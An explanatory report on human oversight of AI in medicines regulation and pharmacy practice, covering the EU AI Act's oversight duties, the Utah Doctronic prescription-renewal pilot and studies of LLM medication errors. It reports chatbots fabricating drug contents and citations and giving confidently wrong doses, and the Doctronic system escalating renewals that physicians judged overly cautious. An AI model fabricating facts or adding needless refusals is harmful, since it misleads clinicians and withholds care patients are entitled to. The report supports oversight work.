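# Human oversight of AI in medicines regulation and pharmacy practice: required skills and allocation of responsibility

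## Medicines decisions, the AI tools used in them and the people who sign

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicines work consists of the arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop an AI system's effect on a decision about a medicine. These decisions range from a regulator authorising a drug for sale to a pharmacist approving its supply to one patient. For most of them, law or professional rules require a qualified person to approve the result. Software now does part of the work that leads to this approval. It drafts application documents, inspects products on the factory line, sorts reports of side effects and flags doubtful prescriptions.

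Regulators have so far left responsibility with the people who already held it. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which registers pharmacists and pharmacy technicians in Great Britain, told them in April 2026 that they remain "personally accountable for their professional practice, even when AI is being used", as The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026). Being accountable means having to explain a decision to a regulator, an employer or a court. How well a person can explain it depends on the decision and on what the software showed them.

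US federal pages now often call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". President Donald Trump ordered executive agencies to change their wording on 29 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order defines SI as covering the technologies that US statute already calls AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines there, has adopted the new term and describes SI as "formerly known as artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026). Some other agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). "AI" remains the usual word in Europe, and it covers the technology under either name.

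### Approving, making and monitoring a medicine

A company that wants to sell a new daily tablet for long-term treatment of MASH, a form of fatty liver disease with inflammation, first needs a licence called a marketing authorisation. It submits evidence on the tablet's quality, safety and benefit, which the regulator's scientists examine. These scientists are called assessors in Europe and reviewers at the FDA. For most new medicines in the EU, assessors from national agencies report to a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission grants the authorisation. In the US, a senior FDA official signs the approval letter. The assessor does not sign the licence, but everyone who signs later relies on the assessor's report because the assessor has examined the data.

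Both companies and regulators use AI in this exchange. Companies use or are exploring generative AI to draft submissions and technical documents and to answer regulators' queries, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), a yearly survey of AI in EU medicines regulation. The usual tool is a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it from patterns in its training data. AI may also have produced some of the evidence. Trials in MASH judge a drug partly by liver biopsies, and in April 2025 the agency published a qualification opinion on AIM-NASH, an AI tool that measures disease activity in biopsy samples. A qualification opinion is the agency's formal view on whether a method suits a stated use in drug development. Regulators' own tools include Elsa, a platform that the FDA is bringing into application review, as Turow (2026) describes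 in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. A single application could soon involve AI in its evidence, drafting and review.

The Observatory report needs some care as evidence because it largely records what companies raised in meetings and procedures with regulators, the names of most of the tools are confidential, and the European Medicines Agency does not present it as a complete review. It repeatedly uses the phrase "used or explored". The report shows that companies want to use AI in particular ways, and often that they already do, but not how common each use is.

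Once the tablet has its licence, the company must make it the same way every time, following binding quality rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). In the EU and the UK, a named professional called the Qualified Person must certify, before each batch goes on sale, that the factory made and tested it according to GMP and the marketing authorisation. US law gives the equivalent power to the manufacturer's quality unit, the people authorised to approve or reject procedures, materials and batches.

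One AI use at this step is automated visual inspection, in which cameras and an image model look for defective units. The European Medicines Agency lists it from a 2024 survey and comments that guardrails inherent in GMP reduce many of the general risks of AI. The comment has some merit, because GMP already requires manufacturers to show that equipment works before relying on it. Qualified Persons also never inspected every tablet themselves; they certified from records of other people's inspections. With automated inspection, they still rely on records, but of inspections done by an AI system.

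In a newer entry in the same list, from 2025, companies told the agency that they use machine learning to predict how a product's measured properties will change over time. The predictions use the product's characteristics and first release tests, without long-term stability data. They are harder to check than a rejected tablet, which a supervisor can inspect directly, because nobody can compare a predicted shelf life with the real tablets until the time has passed.

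Safety monitoring begins before approval and continues for as long as the medicine is on sale. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. EU and UK law require the company to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who oversees the system and answers for it. US rules put the reporting duties on the company but don't require that post. Pharmacovigilance relies on individual case safety reports, each an account of one patient's suspected reaction. The European Medicines Agency reports that AI is being used or explored to extract information from these reports, code it in MedDRA (the standard dictionary of medical terms for this purpose), translate text, write the narrative and support medical review.

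Suppose a nurse in Lisbon writes that a patient on the MASH tablet has turned yellow. Software extracts the patient's age, the drug and the dates, codes the event as jaundice, translates the letter into English and writes a summary. If the extraction step misses a line about a course of antibiotics, everything after it will be consistent but incomplete. Unlike the clerical tasks before it in the agency's list, medical review requires somebody to judge whether the tablet, the antibiotic or the liver disease itself caused the jaundice. Making that judgement is much of the purpose of pharmacovigilance.

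### Prescribing and dispensing

The prescriber signs next. *Principles of effective prescription writing for pharmacist prescribers* explains that the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 define who may prescribe in the UK and under what conditions. The prescriber is often a doctor, but pharmacists can also qualify, and in *Pharmacy supervision* (2023) the UK government expected all newly qualified pharmacists to register as prescribers from 2026.

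Prescribers meet AI mostly as clinical decision support, which Marshall (2026), in *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*, defines as tools that bring together patient information, clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care. If the patient with MASH already takes a statin, for example, a warning about the combination may appear as the doctor types. *AI uses in healthcare* (2026), guidance from the Pharmacists' Defence Association, which represents and insures pharmacists, puts interaction alerts and dose recommendations among the higher-risk uses because they bear directly on care, and stock forecasting and appointment booking among the lower-risk ones. Many of these alerts use fixed rules rather than a learned model. The association counts both kinds as AI for its purposes wherever they influence a professional decision. That seems right for a discussion of oversight,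 because a pharmacist who sees a warning usually cannot tell which kind produced it.

Community pharmacies in the UK dispense about 1.3 billion items a year, according to the UK government's *Pharmacy supervision consultation* (2025). For decades the law has required a pharmacist to carry out or supervise the preparation, dispensing and sale of prescription medicines, without defining "supervise". The government traced the resulting disagreement to two court cases. Lawyers read a 1943 case as requiring direct supervision of each transaction, while the judgment in a 1992 case treated supervision as a matter of degree that depends on what the profession regards as best practice.

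New legislation loosens the rules on pharmacist supervision. Pharmacists can already authorise staff to hand out checked and bagged prescriptions in their absence, and the remaining provisions take effect on 10 December 2026, Pharmacy Business reported. From then, a pharmacist in Great Britain may authorise a registered pharmacy technician to dispense, or to supervise others dispensing, without the pharmacist's direct supervision. The UK government said explicitly that pharmacists must still judge whether a prescription is clinically appropriate, and that a responsible pharmacist stays in charge of every retail pharmacy.

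Automation of dispensing is also growing. In summer 2026 a company called MedPal AI opened a robotic centre able to fulfil more than 300,000 prescription items a month, according to *PDA releases guidance on AI usage in pharmacies* (Ryder, 2026). As technicians and robots take on more of the dispensing, the pharmacist's part in it is shrinking towards clinical judgement.

### The clinical check and the accuracy check

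That judgement is one of two checks on a prescription, and people outside pharmacy tend to confuse them. In the clinical check, a pharmacist judges whether the prescribed medicine is safe and suitable for the patient, given factors such as their other medicines, kidney function, age and possible pregnancy. The accuracy check confirms that the drug, strength, quantity and label match the prescription. If the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, the medicine can pass the accuracy check and still harm the patient.

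Under the UK competence standard from Skills for Health, whoever performs the final accuracy check must first make sure that an appropriate person has done the clinical check. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Understanding the Responsibilities of Pharmacists and Pharmacy Technicians* separates the two checks more sharply than most. Technicians are responsible for the technical side of what they check and pharmacists for therapeutic appropriateness, and a technician may not release even a refill until the therapeutic check is complete. American practice often combines the two checks. Kendall Hunt's *The Pharmacist's Final Check*, part of a textbook, describes a single legally required step in which the pharmacist compares the prescription with the patient's profile and the label with the product, though some states let trained technicians verify the product.

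Machines are well suited to the accuracy check because the prescription and the medicine are both in the pharmacy to be compared. EMIS's *ScriptCheck*, an add-on to a British dispensing system, uses scanning to help match label, pack and patient, and image-recognition software can do a similar check on loose pills. A person holding the box and the prescription can see when the scanner is wrong.

The clinical check has no comparable reference against which to test the answer, and some of the information it depends on may not be in the pharmacy's computer. Suppliers have still automated part of it by reusing an earlier human judgement. According to Cegedim's *Clinical Check* help page, a downloaded prescription gets the status "Checked - Auto" if the patient matches a local record, somebody has manually checked the same medicine within a set period of up to six months, the directions, quantity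 and cautions have not changed, and no new warnings have appeared. Any other prescription gets "Requires Check". Schedule 2 and 3 controlled drugs and high-risk medicines always need a manual check, and a pharmacist who has doubts can reset the status by hand. When a prescription passes, the software acknowledges again the warnings that a person acknowledged last time, and if a further labelling feature is switched on, the dispenser only has to select "Finish". These conditions appear to be fixed rules, with no sign of a learned model, but they still mean that a pharmacist could check the MASH prescription in January and not look at it again until July.

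Whether that is acceptable is still disputed. EMIS, whose product works in a similar way, describes the skipped checks as unnecessary because neither the medicine nor the recorded patient details have changed. In 2023 the Pharmacists' Defence Association, in *PDA issue advice to members as commercial pressure to reduce clinical checks*, urged its members to check every supply, because a patient's health can change while the prescription stays the same. The advice was prompted by employers who wanted one check to cover repeats for as long as 12 months. The association said members had reported significant incidents, but gave no numbers.

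The association is right about the gap. If a blood test at the surgery shows failing kidneys and nobody tells the pharmacy, nothing on Cegedim's list would stop it dispensing the next box. But a pharmacist reading the same pharmacy record would also miss the problem unless they asked the patient or opened the surgery's notes. The safety added by the fresh check therefore depends on how often pharmacists use it to find new information, and neither the suppliers nor the association offer figures on that.

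Other developers want software to make the clinical assessment itself. The Singapore hospital group NUHS has built MedVerify, which reviews medication orders for dose, contraindications and interactions. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy in tests before formal validation. The group plans to introduce it and related tools gradually from the end of 2027, hoping to save up to 850 pharmacist hours a week. An overall accuracy figure does not show how many of the dangerous orders the tool passed as safe, which is what a pharmacist would most want to know.

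### What the reviewer sees

Three kinds of AI tool have appeared along the tablet's route. The useful distinction for the person who signs is what they receive from each one.

A classifier gives a label or a score, such as "reject this tablet", "disease activity 4" or "interaction likely". It usually gives no reasons, so checking the output means going back to the tablet or the biopsy. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because a missed item passes along with all the good ones. One remedy is to use a second tool that is built differently. ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities that might damage DNA, provides for a statistical model, which may use machine learning, alongside a system of expert-written rules. The European Medicines Agency describes the predictions as informing assessors' evaluation of the wider evidence.

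An LLM gives the reviewer prose, which may be well written whether or not it is true. *Applications of AI in pharmacy practice* (2025), an introductory article for pharmacists, warns that such models can produce plausible falsehoods that a reader without subject knowledge will struggle to spot, and that they can give different answers to the same question at different times. Asking again is therefore a weak check. The article advises confirming any clinical information that will affect a patient against reliable medicines references. This works for statements the LLM has made, but it helps less when a summary leaves something out, like the antibiotics in the letter from Lisbon. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to return to the original.

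The FDA defines agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and execute multi-step actions, with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. It has made agents available to all its staff for voluntary use. In safety monitoring, an agent might search the literature, select the relevant cases, extract the details and draft an assessment. The reviewer may receive only the draft, although the worst error could be among the cases the agent did not select. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether a person sees those excluded cases before drafting starts.

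## What counts as human oversight

People use the term "human oversight" for several ways of supervising an AI agent, such as one that selects cases and drafts a safety assessment from them. These arrangements differ in how many outputs a person reviews, whether the person reviews them before or after they take effect, and what the person can do about a bad one.

### From full review to a bare signature

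In the most demanding arrangement, usually called a "human in the loop", a person checks every output against the evidence before anyone uses it. For example, a pharmacist reads the prescription, the software's warnings and the patient's record before approving supply. Only this arrangement gives a person the chance to stop every error before it reaches a patient. It also takes the most staff time, which buyers often want the software to save.

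An employer may instead have someone review only a sample of outputs. If a pharmacist checks one output in twenty, the other nineteen patients get a result that nobody has checked. The sample helps the employer estimate how often the system goes wrong, although small samples reveal little about rare errors. If reviewers find no errors in 250 random outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number checked). In a service handling 10,000 items a month, that would be about 120 errors a month.

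With a "human on the loop", the system's outputs take effect automatically while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, the supervisor of a tablet inspection line watches the reject rate and can stop the line. This works for faults that produce a signal, such as a jump in rejected tablets, but a rise in missed defects may not change the reject rate noticeably.

Last, a person may sign a result without examining it. A court or regulator then knows whom to ask about the result, but the signature does nothing to catch errors. A signer who takes the blame for a system's error that they had no real power to prevent is a liability sink. By contrast, a Qualified Person who certifies a batch from other people's inspection records has examined evidence, provided they read the records and could refuse the batch.

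The paperwork may not show which arrangement is in use. A pharmacist with 300 items to approve by closing time can go from fully reviewing each one to just signing, without anyone deciding on the change, and the log will contain 300 approvals either way.

### The conditions for real oversight

In philosophy and law, the most useful attempt to say when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

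- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: they can choose a course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do what the role is for.

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. Self-control also includes the ability to stay attentive, which the job itself can undermine. They give the example of someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

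The paper does not list time as a separate condition, but treats time pressure as something that damages epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. For medicines work, time should be listed separately because an employer sets it and an inspector can ask about it. Epistemic access should also be split into access to the evidence and understanding of it. A pharmacist may have the full record open but not know that two drugs interact, or may know the pharmacology but have no access to the record, and training solves only the lack of knowledge. The practical conditions are access to the evidence, understanding, time, power to refuse and a motive to use that power.

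On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. So a pharmacist whose employer gave them no way to see a blood test result is not morally responsible for missing it, even if their name is on the supply. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this to law, where definitions of responsibility vary. The pharmacist remains accountable to the professional regulator whether or not they are morally responsible.

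The definition relies too heavily on the word "sufficient". Someone has sufficient knowledge if they know enough to reduce the risk, so an inspector can confirm that the record was on the screen but can't tell from the definition whether the pharmacist knew enough. Only a count of missed errors would show that. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, which is fair for a general theory.

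Fitting intentions may also be less necessary than the other conditions. A resentful pharmacist who checks thoroughly because the employer plants known errors among the real cases would catch as many mistakes as a devoted one. One could answer that the resentful pharmacist now has the right intention, though for the wrong reason. In practice, employers should look at what they reward. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly argues that software designers can't prevent bad intentions but can make the work more motivating.

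### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation using it.

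Article 14(4) then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies. A pharmacist using a dose checker would need to know, for example, that nobody had tested it on children.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, against evidence one could have checked.
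- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 beside an interaction warning could be a probability or a grade of severity.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it safely. In a dispensing robot, a safe stop should leave staff able to find and supply the medicines by hand.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for certain biometric identification systems, which has no bearing on medicines.

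Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the duties on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Intentions have little direct equivalent in the text. They also note that Article 14(4) covers understanding the system's output but does not mention its input. This is a serious gap for pharmacy, where the most dangerous error may be a fact missing from the input. The duty on automation bias also looks weak, since a provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual.

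Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals or pharmacy chains, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These people must be competent and trained for the particular task, beyond the general AI literacy that Article 4 addresses. A locum pharmacist who has to ring head office before overriding an alert arguably lacks authority. Neither article explicitly mentions enough time for oversight, but the duty to provide support is the natural basis for arguing for it. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if they suspect a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This partly closes the gap on inputs, but it concerns data quality and does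 not give the reviewer a right to see a particular patient's record.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a human on the loop if that is proportionate to the risk.

### Which medicines tools are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an outside body. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses one patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Under the current device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs outside assessment. An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and access to essential services.

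Most of the tools in medicines regulation fit neither route. The classifications below are only probable because they depend on what the supplier says the product is for.

| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that checks a patient's medicines for interactions or dose | High-risk | Medical device needing outside assessment |
| AI reading of biopsies to guide a patient's treatment | High-risk | Diagnostic software under device law |
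| AI built and used only for drug research | Outside | Research exemption |
| Image recognition that matches a pack to a prescription | Usually outside | Checks the supply, without assessing treatment |
| Camera that rejects defective tablets | Outside | Not a medical device or an Annex III use |
| LLM that drafts a marketing application or case narrative | Outside | Not a medical device or an Annex III use |
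| Tool that sorts side-effect reports | Outside | Annex III covers emergency triage of patients, not reports |
| Software that scores pharmacists' performance | High-risk | Annex III covers monitoring of workers |

Alerts based purely on human-written rules are generally outside the Act's definition of AI, though device law may still cover them. The Act would therefore not cover some of the tools that the Pharmacists' Defence Association treats as AI. Other law can still apply to tools outside the high-risk class. For example, GMP governs the tablet camera, and a draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide would add rules specific to AI.

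Even for high-risk tools, the duties are not yet in force. EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them, Parliament endorsed the change on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Client Alert* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the adopted text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hospital using an AI dose checker therefore has about 20 months before Article 26 binds it, and an employer that uses software to score its pharmacists has one year.

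### Summaries, discarded reports and speed targets

Suppose a pharmacist approves a prescription after reading an AI summary of the patient's notes, without access to the notes. They can reject the prescription and catch a statement that makes no clinical sense, but they cannot check the notes for omissions. They are checking only whether the summary is plausible, which should not count as reviewing the patient's treatment. Access to the notes changes that only if the pharmacist has time to use it, and a record that takes four minutes to open is little help when they have one minute per item.

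A triage tool creates a similar problem on a larger scale. For example, it might sort 1,000 possible side-effect reports, send 100 to an assessor and file the other 900 unread. Sterz and colleagues list preselection as something that can help a reviewer, since a person with fewer outputs can give each one more attention. This applies to the 100 reports the assessor reads, but the other 900 get no human oversight unless somebody checks a sample of them. Even if a random sample of 50 contained no reports that should have gone to the assessor, there could still be roughly 50 among the rest.

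A reviewer whose employer also measures speed is harder to classify, because they may have the record, the knowledge and the formal power to refuse. Suppose the target is 60 prescriptions an hour. Approving one takes seconds, but questioning one means phoning a surgery and getting a worse score. Sterz and colleagues discuss this kind of role conflict and add that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can erode motivation and attention. Whether this is still oversight depends on how heavily refusing is penalised. The arrangement may work if the employer leaves queried items out of the speed target, but it is not oversight if a pharmacist can meet the target only by approving nearly everything.

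### Utah's AI prescription renewals

A trial in Utah was designed to use most of these arrangements in turn. Since January 2026, a system built by the company Doctronic has handled Utah residents' requests to renew medicines that a licensed prescriber has already ordered. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived its own rules to allow this and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

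The original terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. In phase one, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. In phase two, they retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

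Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement has no such rule, but the state has since adopted a similar one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is a substantial improvement, because the list had about 190 drugs and 250 patients in total would have meant little more than one patient per drug on average.

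Once a group reaches phase two, the dispensing pharmacist is the first person able to stop a bad renewal. Doctronic must mark its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a company physician. The agreement also provides for an LLM to review every patient conversation, which may catch errors but is not human oversight.

Every prescription carries a physician's name. According to the state's FAQ, a physician approves each renewal either directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. Under the agreement with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a company clinician who facilitates a renewal "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. After phase one, most of these physicians will sign without prior examination. Patients can still sue, but the waiver protects the physicians from professional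 discipline for an arrangement they may not control. That is reasonable, but it leaves less reason to treat the name as a safeguard. The waiver is also hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", unless the parties have since changed the clause.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. So in every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that the first physician was not ready to approve. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the escalations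 overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed those disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians approved 97 per cent of all the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because renewals that the first physician approved apparently weren't reviewed again. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, so their agreement doesn't show how often a full record would have changed the answer. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah said that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other.

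It's also unclear what result would count as failure, because the signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure. For a separate pilot of renewals by Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short of these thresholds.

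The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the service was live, called in April for its immediate suspension. Its main clinical argument was that every refill requires reassessment, because a patient can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Members also worried about liability. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that individual physicians cannot opt their patients out, and quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith: "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in support of strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

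State officials explained in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that they refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good reason to continue phase one, but it does not justify the later phases, which remove that review.

The state's better argument compares the AI system with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most US states can supply some emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a doctor who approves refills with little review. But Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term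 treatment, where the memo acknowledges that older test results and notes matter most.

The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to the patient's health record, partly on the grounds that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and chlorthalidone. In the same memo, the office called kidney tests relevant for metformin and proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health record or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline. It also recommended asking patients about bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners, and removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that has since come off the list.

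The memo also addressed liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, so all published results come from a period when physicians approved every renewal before it was issued. The initial term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the state makes a new decision to extend it.

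## Why an expert has to check AI output

Utah's plan withdraws the physician's review in stages, which is sensible only if that review no longer catches errors that matter. The general case for expert review rests on four premises:

- AI output in medicines work is sometimes wrong in ways that could harm a patient.
- The error does not show on the surface.
- A qualified person who has the evidence can detect it.
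- Somebody must answer for the decision and be able to give reasons for it.

The argument depends on all four claims. If mistakes were obvious, an untrained person could catch them, and if experts couldn't detect them, expert review would only add delay and a formal sign-off. There is good evidence that AI makes harmful errors that are hard to notice, but the evidence that experts improve on its output is more mixed.

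### How often AI output is wrong

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the coded health records of 277 adults in north-west England. The model had no access to reference books or free-text notes, and an experienced clinician graded its reviews. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem needing action, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. But its review was fully correct, including what to do about each problem, for only 46.9 per cent of patients.

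The clinician judged that about 92 per cent of the failures would cause no or mild harm if somebody acted on them without review, and 7.5 per cent would cause moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop verapamil immediately in a patient who needed it to control their heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The researchers deliberately included many patients with risky prescriptions, so these rates don't apply to an ordinary GP surgery. The clinician also saw the model's answers while forming their own judgement, which probably made the model look better than it was.

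Chatbots did worse when the test counted every problem in a prescription. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (April 2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, and each chatbot missed between 30 and 55 per cent of them. Kimi's 30 per cent is a fairer guide than the 55 per cent from gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. The test counted trivial and dangerous problems equally.

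When ChatGPT-5 checked for drug interactions, its more obvious fault was false alarms. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asking only for major or contraindicated interactions. The answers were compared with UpToDate, a reference database that hospitals subscribe to. Of 726 alerts, 349 matched no interaction in the database, and only 80 matched one in the two most serious grades. The model also missed 25 interactions that the database rates as major.

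These counts are approximate because the paper reports two figures that can't both be right: a median of zero database interactions per patient, and 84 of the 101 patients with at least one serious interaction. Its headline sensitivity of about 70 per cent describes how often the two systems gave the same severity grade, not how often interactions were detected.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available chatbots in mid-2025 on three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. Agreement with the antibiotic doses that the investigators had drawn from the literature ranged from 28 per cent for Gemini to 94 per cent for OpenEvidence, a product built for clinicians. When an investigator repeated a question, the same chatbot often gave a different dose. Experts may also differ on such difficult cases, but daily doses for one patient sometimes varied tenfold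 or more.

The main evidence on prescription directions is now dated. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared an early version of Claude with MEDIC, a specialised system that Amazon Pharmacy used to turn prescribers' instructions into clear directions. On 1,200 prescriptions, Claude made 4.38 times as many errors that pharmacists would have to catch as MEDIC did. One of Claude's errors was an extra bedtime dose of insulin, which could kill. When a direction failed MEDIC's safety rules, the system stopped and left the work to a person. In live use, MEDIC cut by a third the number of errors that pharmacists had to send back.

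Scores for complete drug regimens also come from older models. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, critical-care specialists would have continued only 55 to 67 per cent of the medicines that GPT-4 and other models of its generation proposed.

All the models in these studies have newer successors, and errors are becoming rarer, but they still occur. In Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues' *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test built from real requests for specialist advice, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 24.6 per cent for the worst system to 2.9 per cent, or about one in 35, for the best. Even a much lower rate would matter at the scale of pharmacy. If one in 10,000 of the 1.3 billion items dispensed in the UK each year carried a harmful error, that would be 130,000 items.

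A more serious objection is that the alternatives to AI also carry risks. Doctors and pharmacists make mistakes, and Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. An AI error rate therefore shows that something should check the output, but not that the checker should be human.

### Errors that look like correct answers

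Hambrick and colleagues tested six chatbots on hypothetical patients, including a 10 kg toddler on continuous dialysis who needed the antibiotic meropenem. Claude used suitable equations from a published model but recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It also converted its own dose into an hourly rate ten times too high. A busy reader could easily accept the total because the mathematics looks competent. Only 37 per cent of the six chatbots' answers acknowledged any uncertainty.

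Fabrication, meaning invented content presented as fact, is easier to find than some other errors because it appears in the text. Monomil XL is a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, but Normand and colleagues' model described it in one case as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel, in another as a calcium channel blocker and in a third as an opioid. A few chatbot answers in the kidney study cited papers that don't exist, and FDA staff have reported similar fabrications in Elsa's output. A pharmacist who looks up the brand or the paper will discover the problem.

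Outdated advice is harder to spot because it used to be correct. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, a review of medicines advice for patients, warns that models without a continuously updated database can give such advice. Suppose the regulator lowers the maximum dose of the MASH tablet for people with poor kidney function. A model trained before the change could give the old dose, and a pharmacist who checked it against an old leaflet would miss the error. Connecting the model to a reference source helps, but somebody has to keep that source up to date. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drew on 583 package-insert entries, and they include the staff time for updating these in its running costs.

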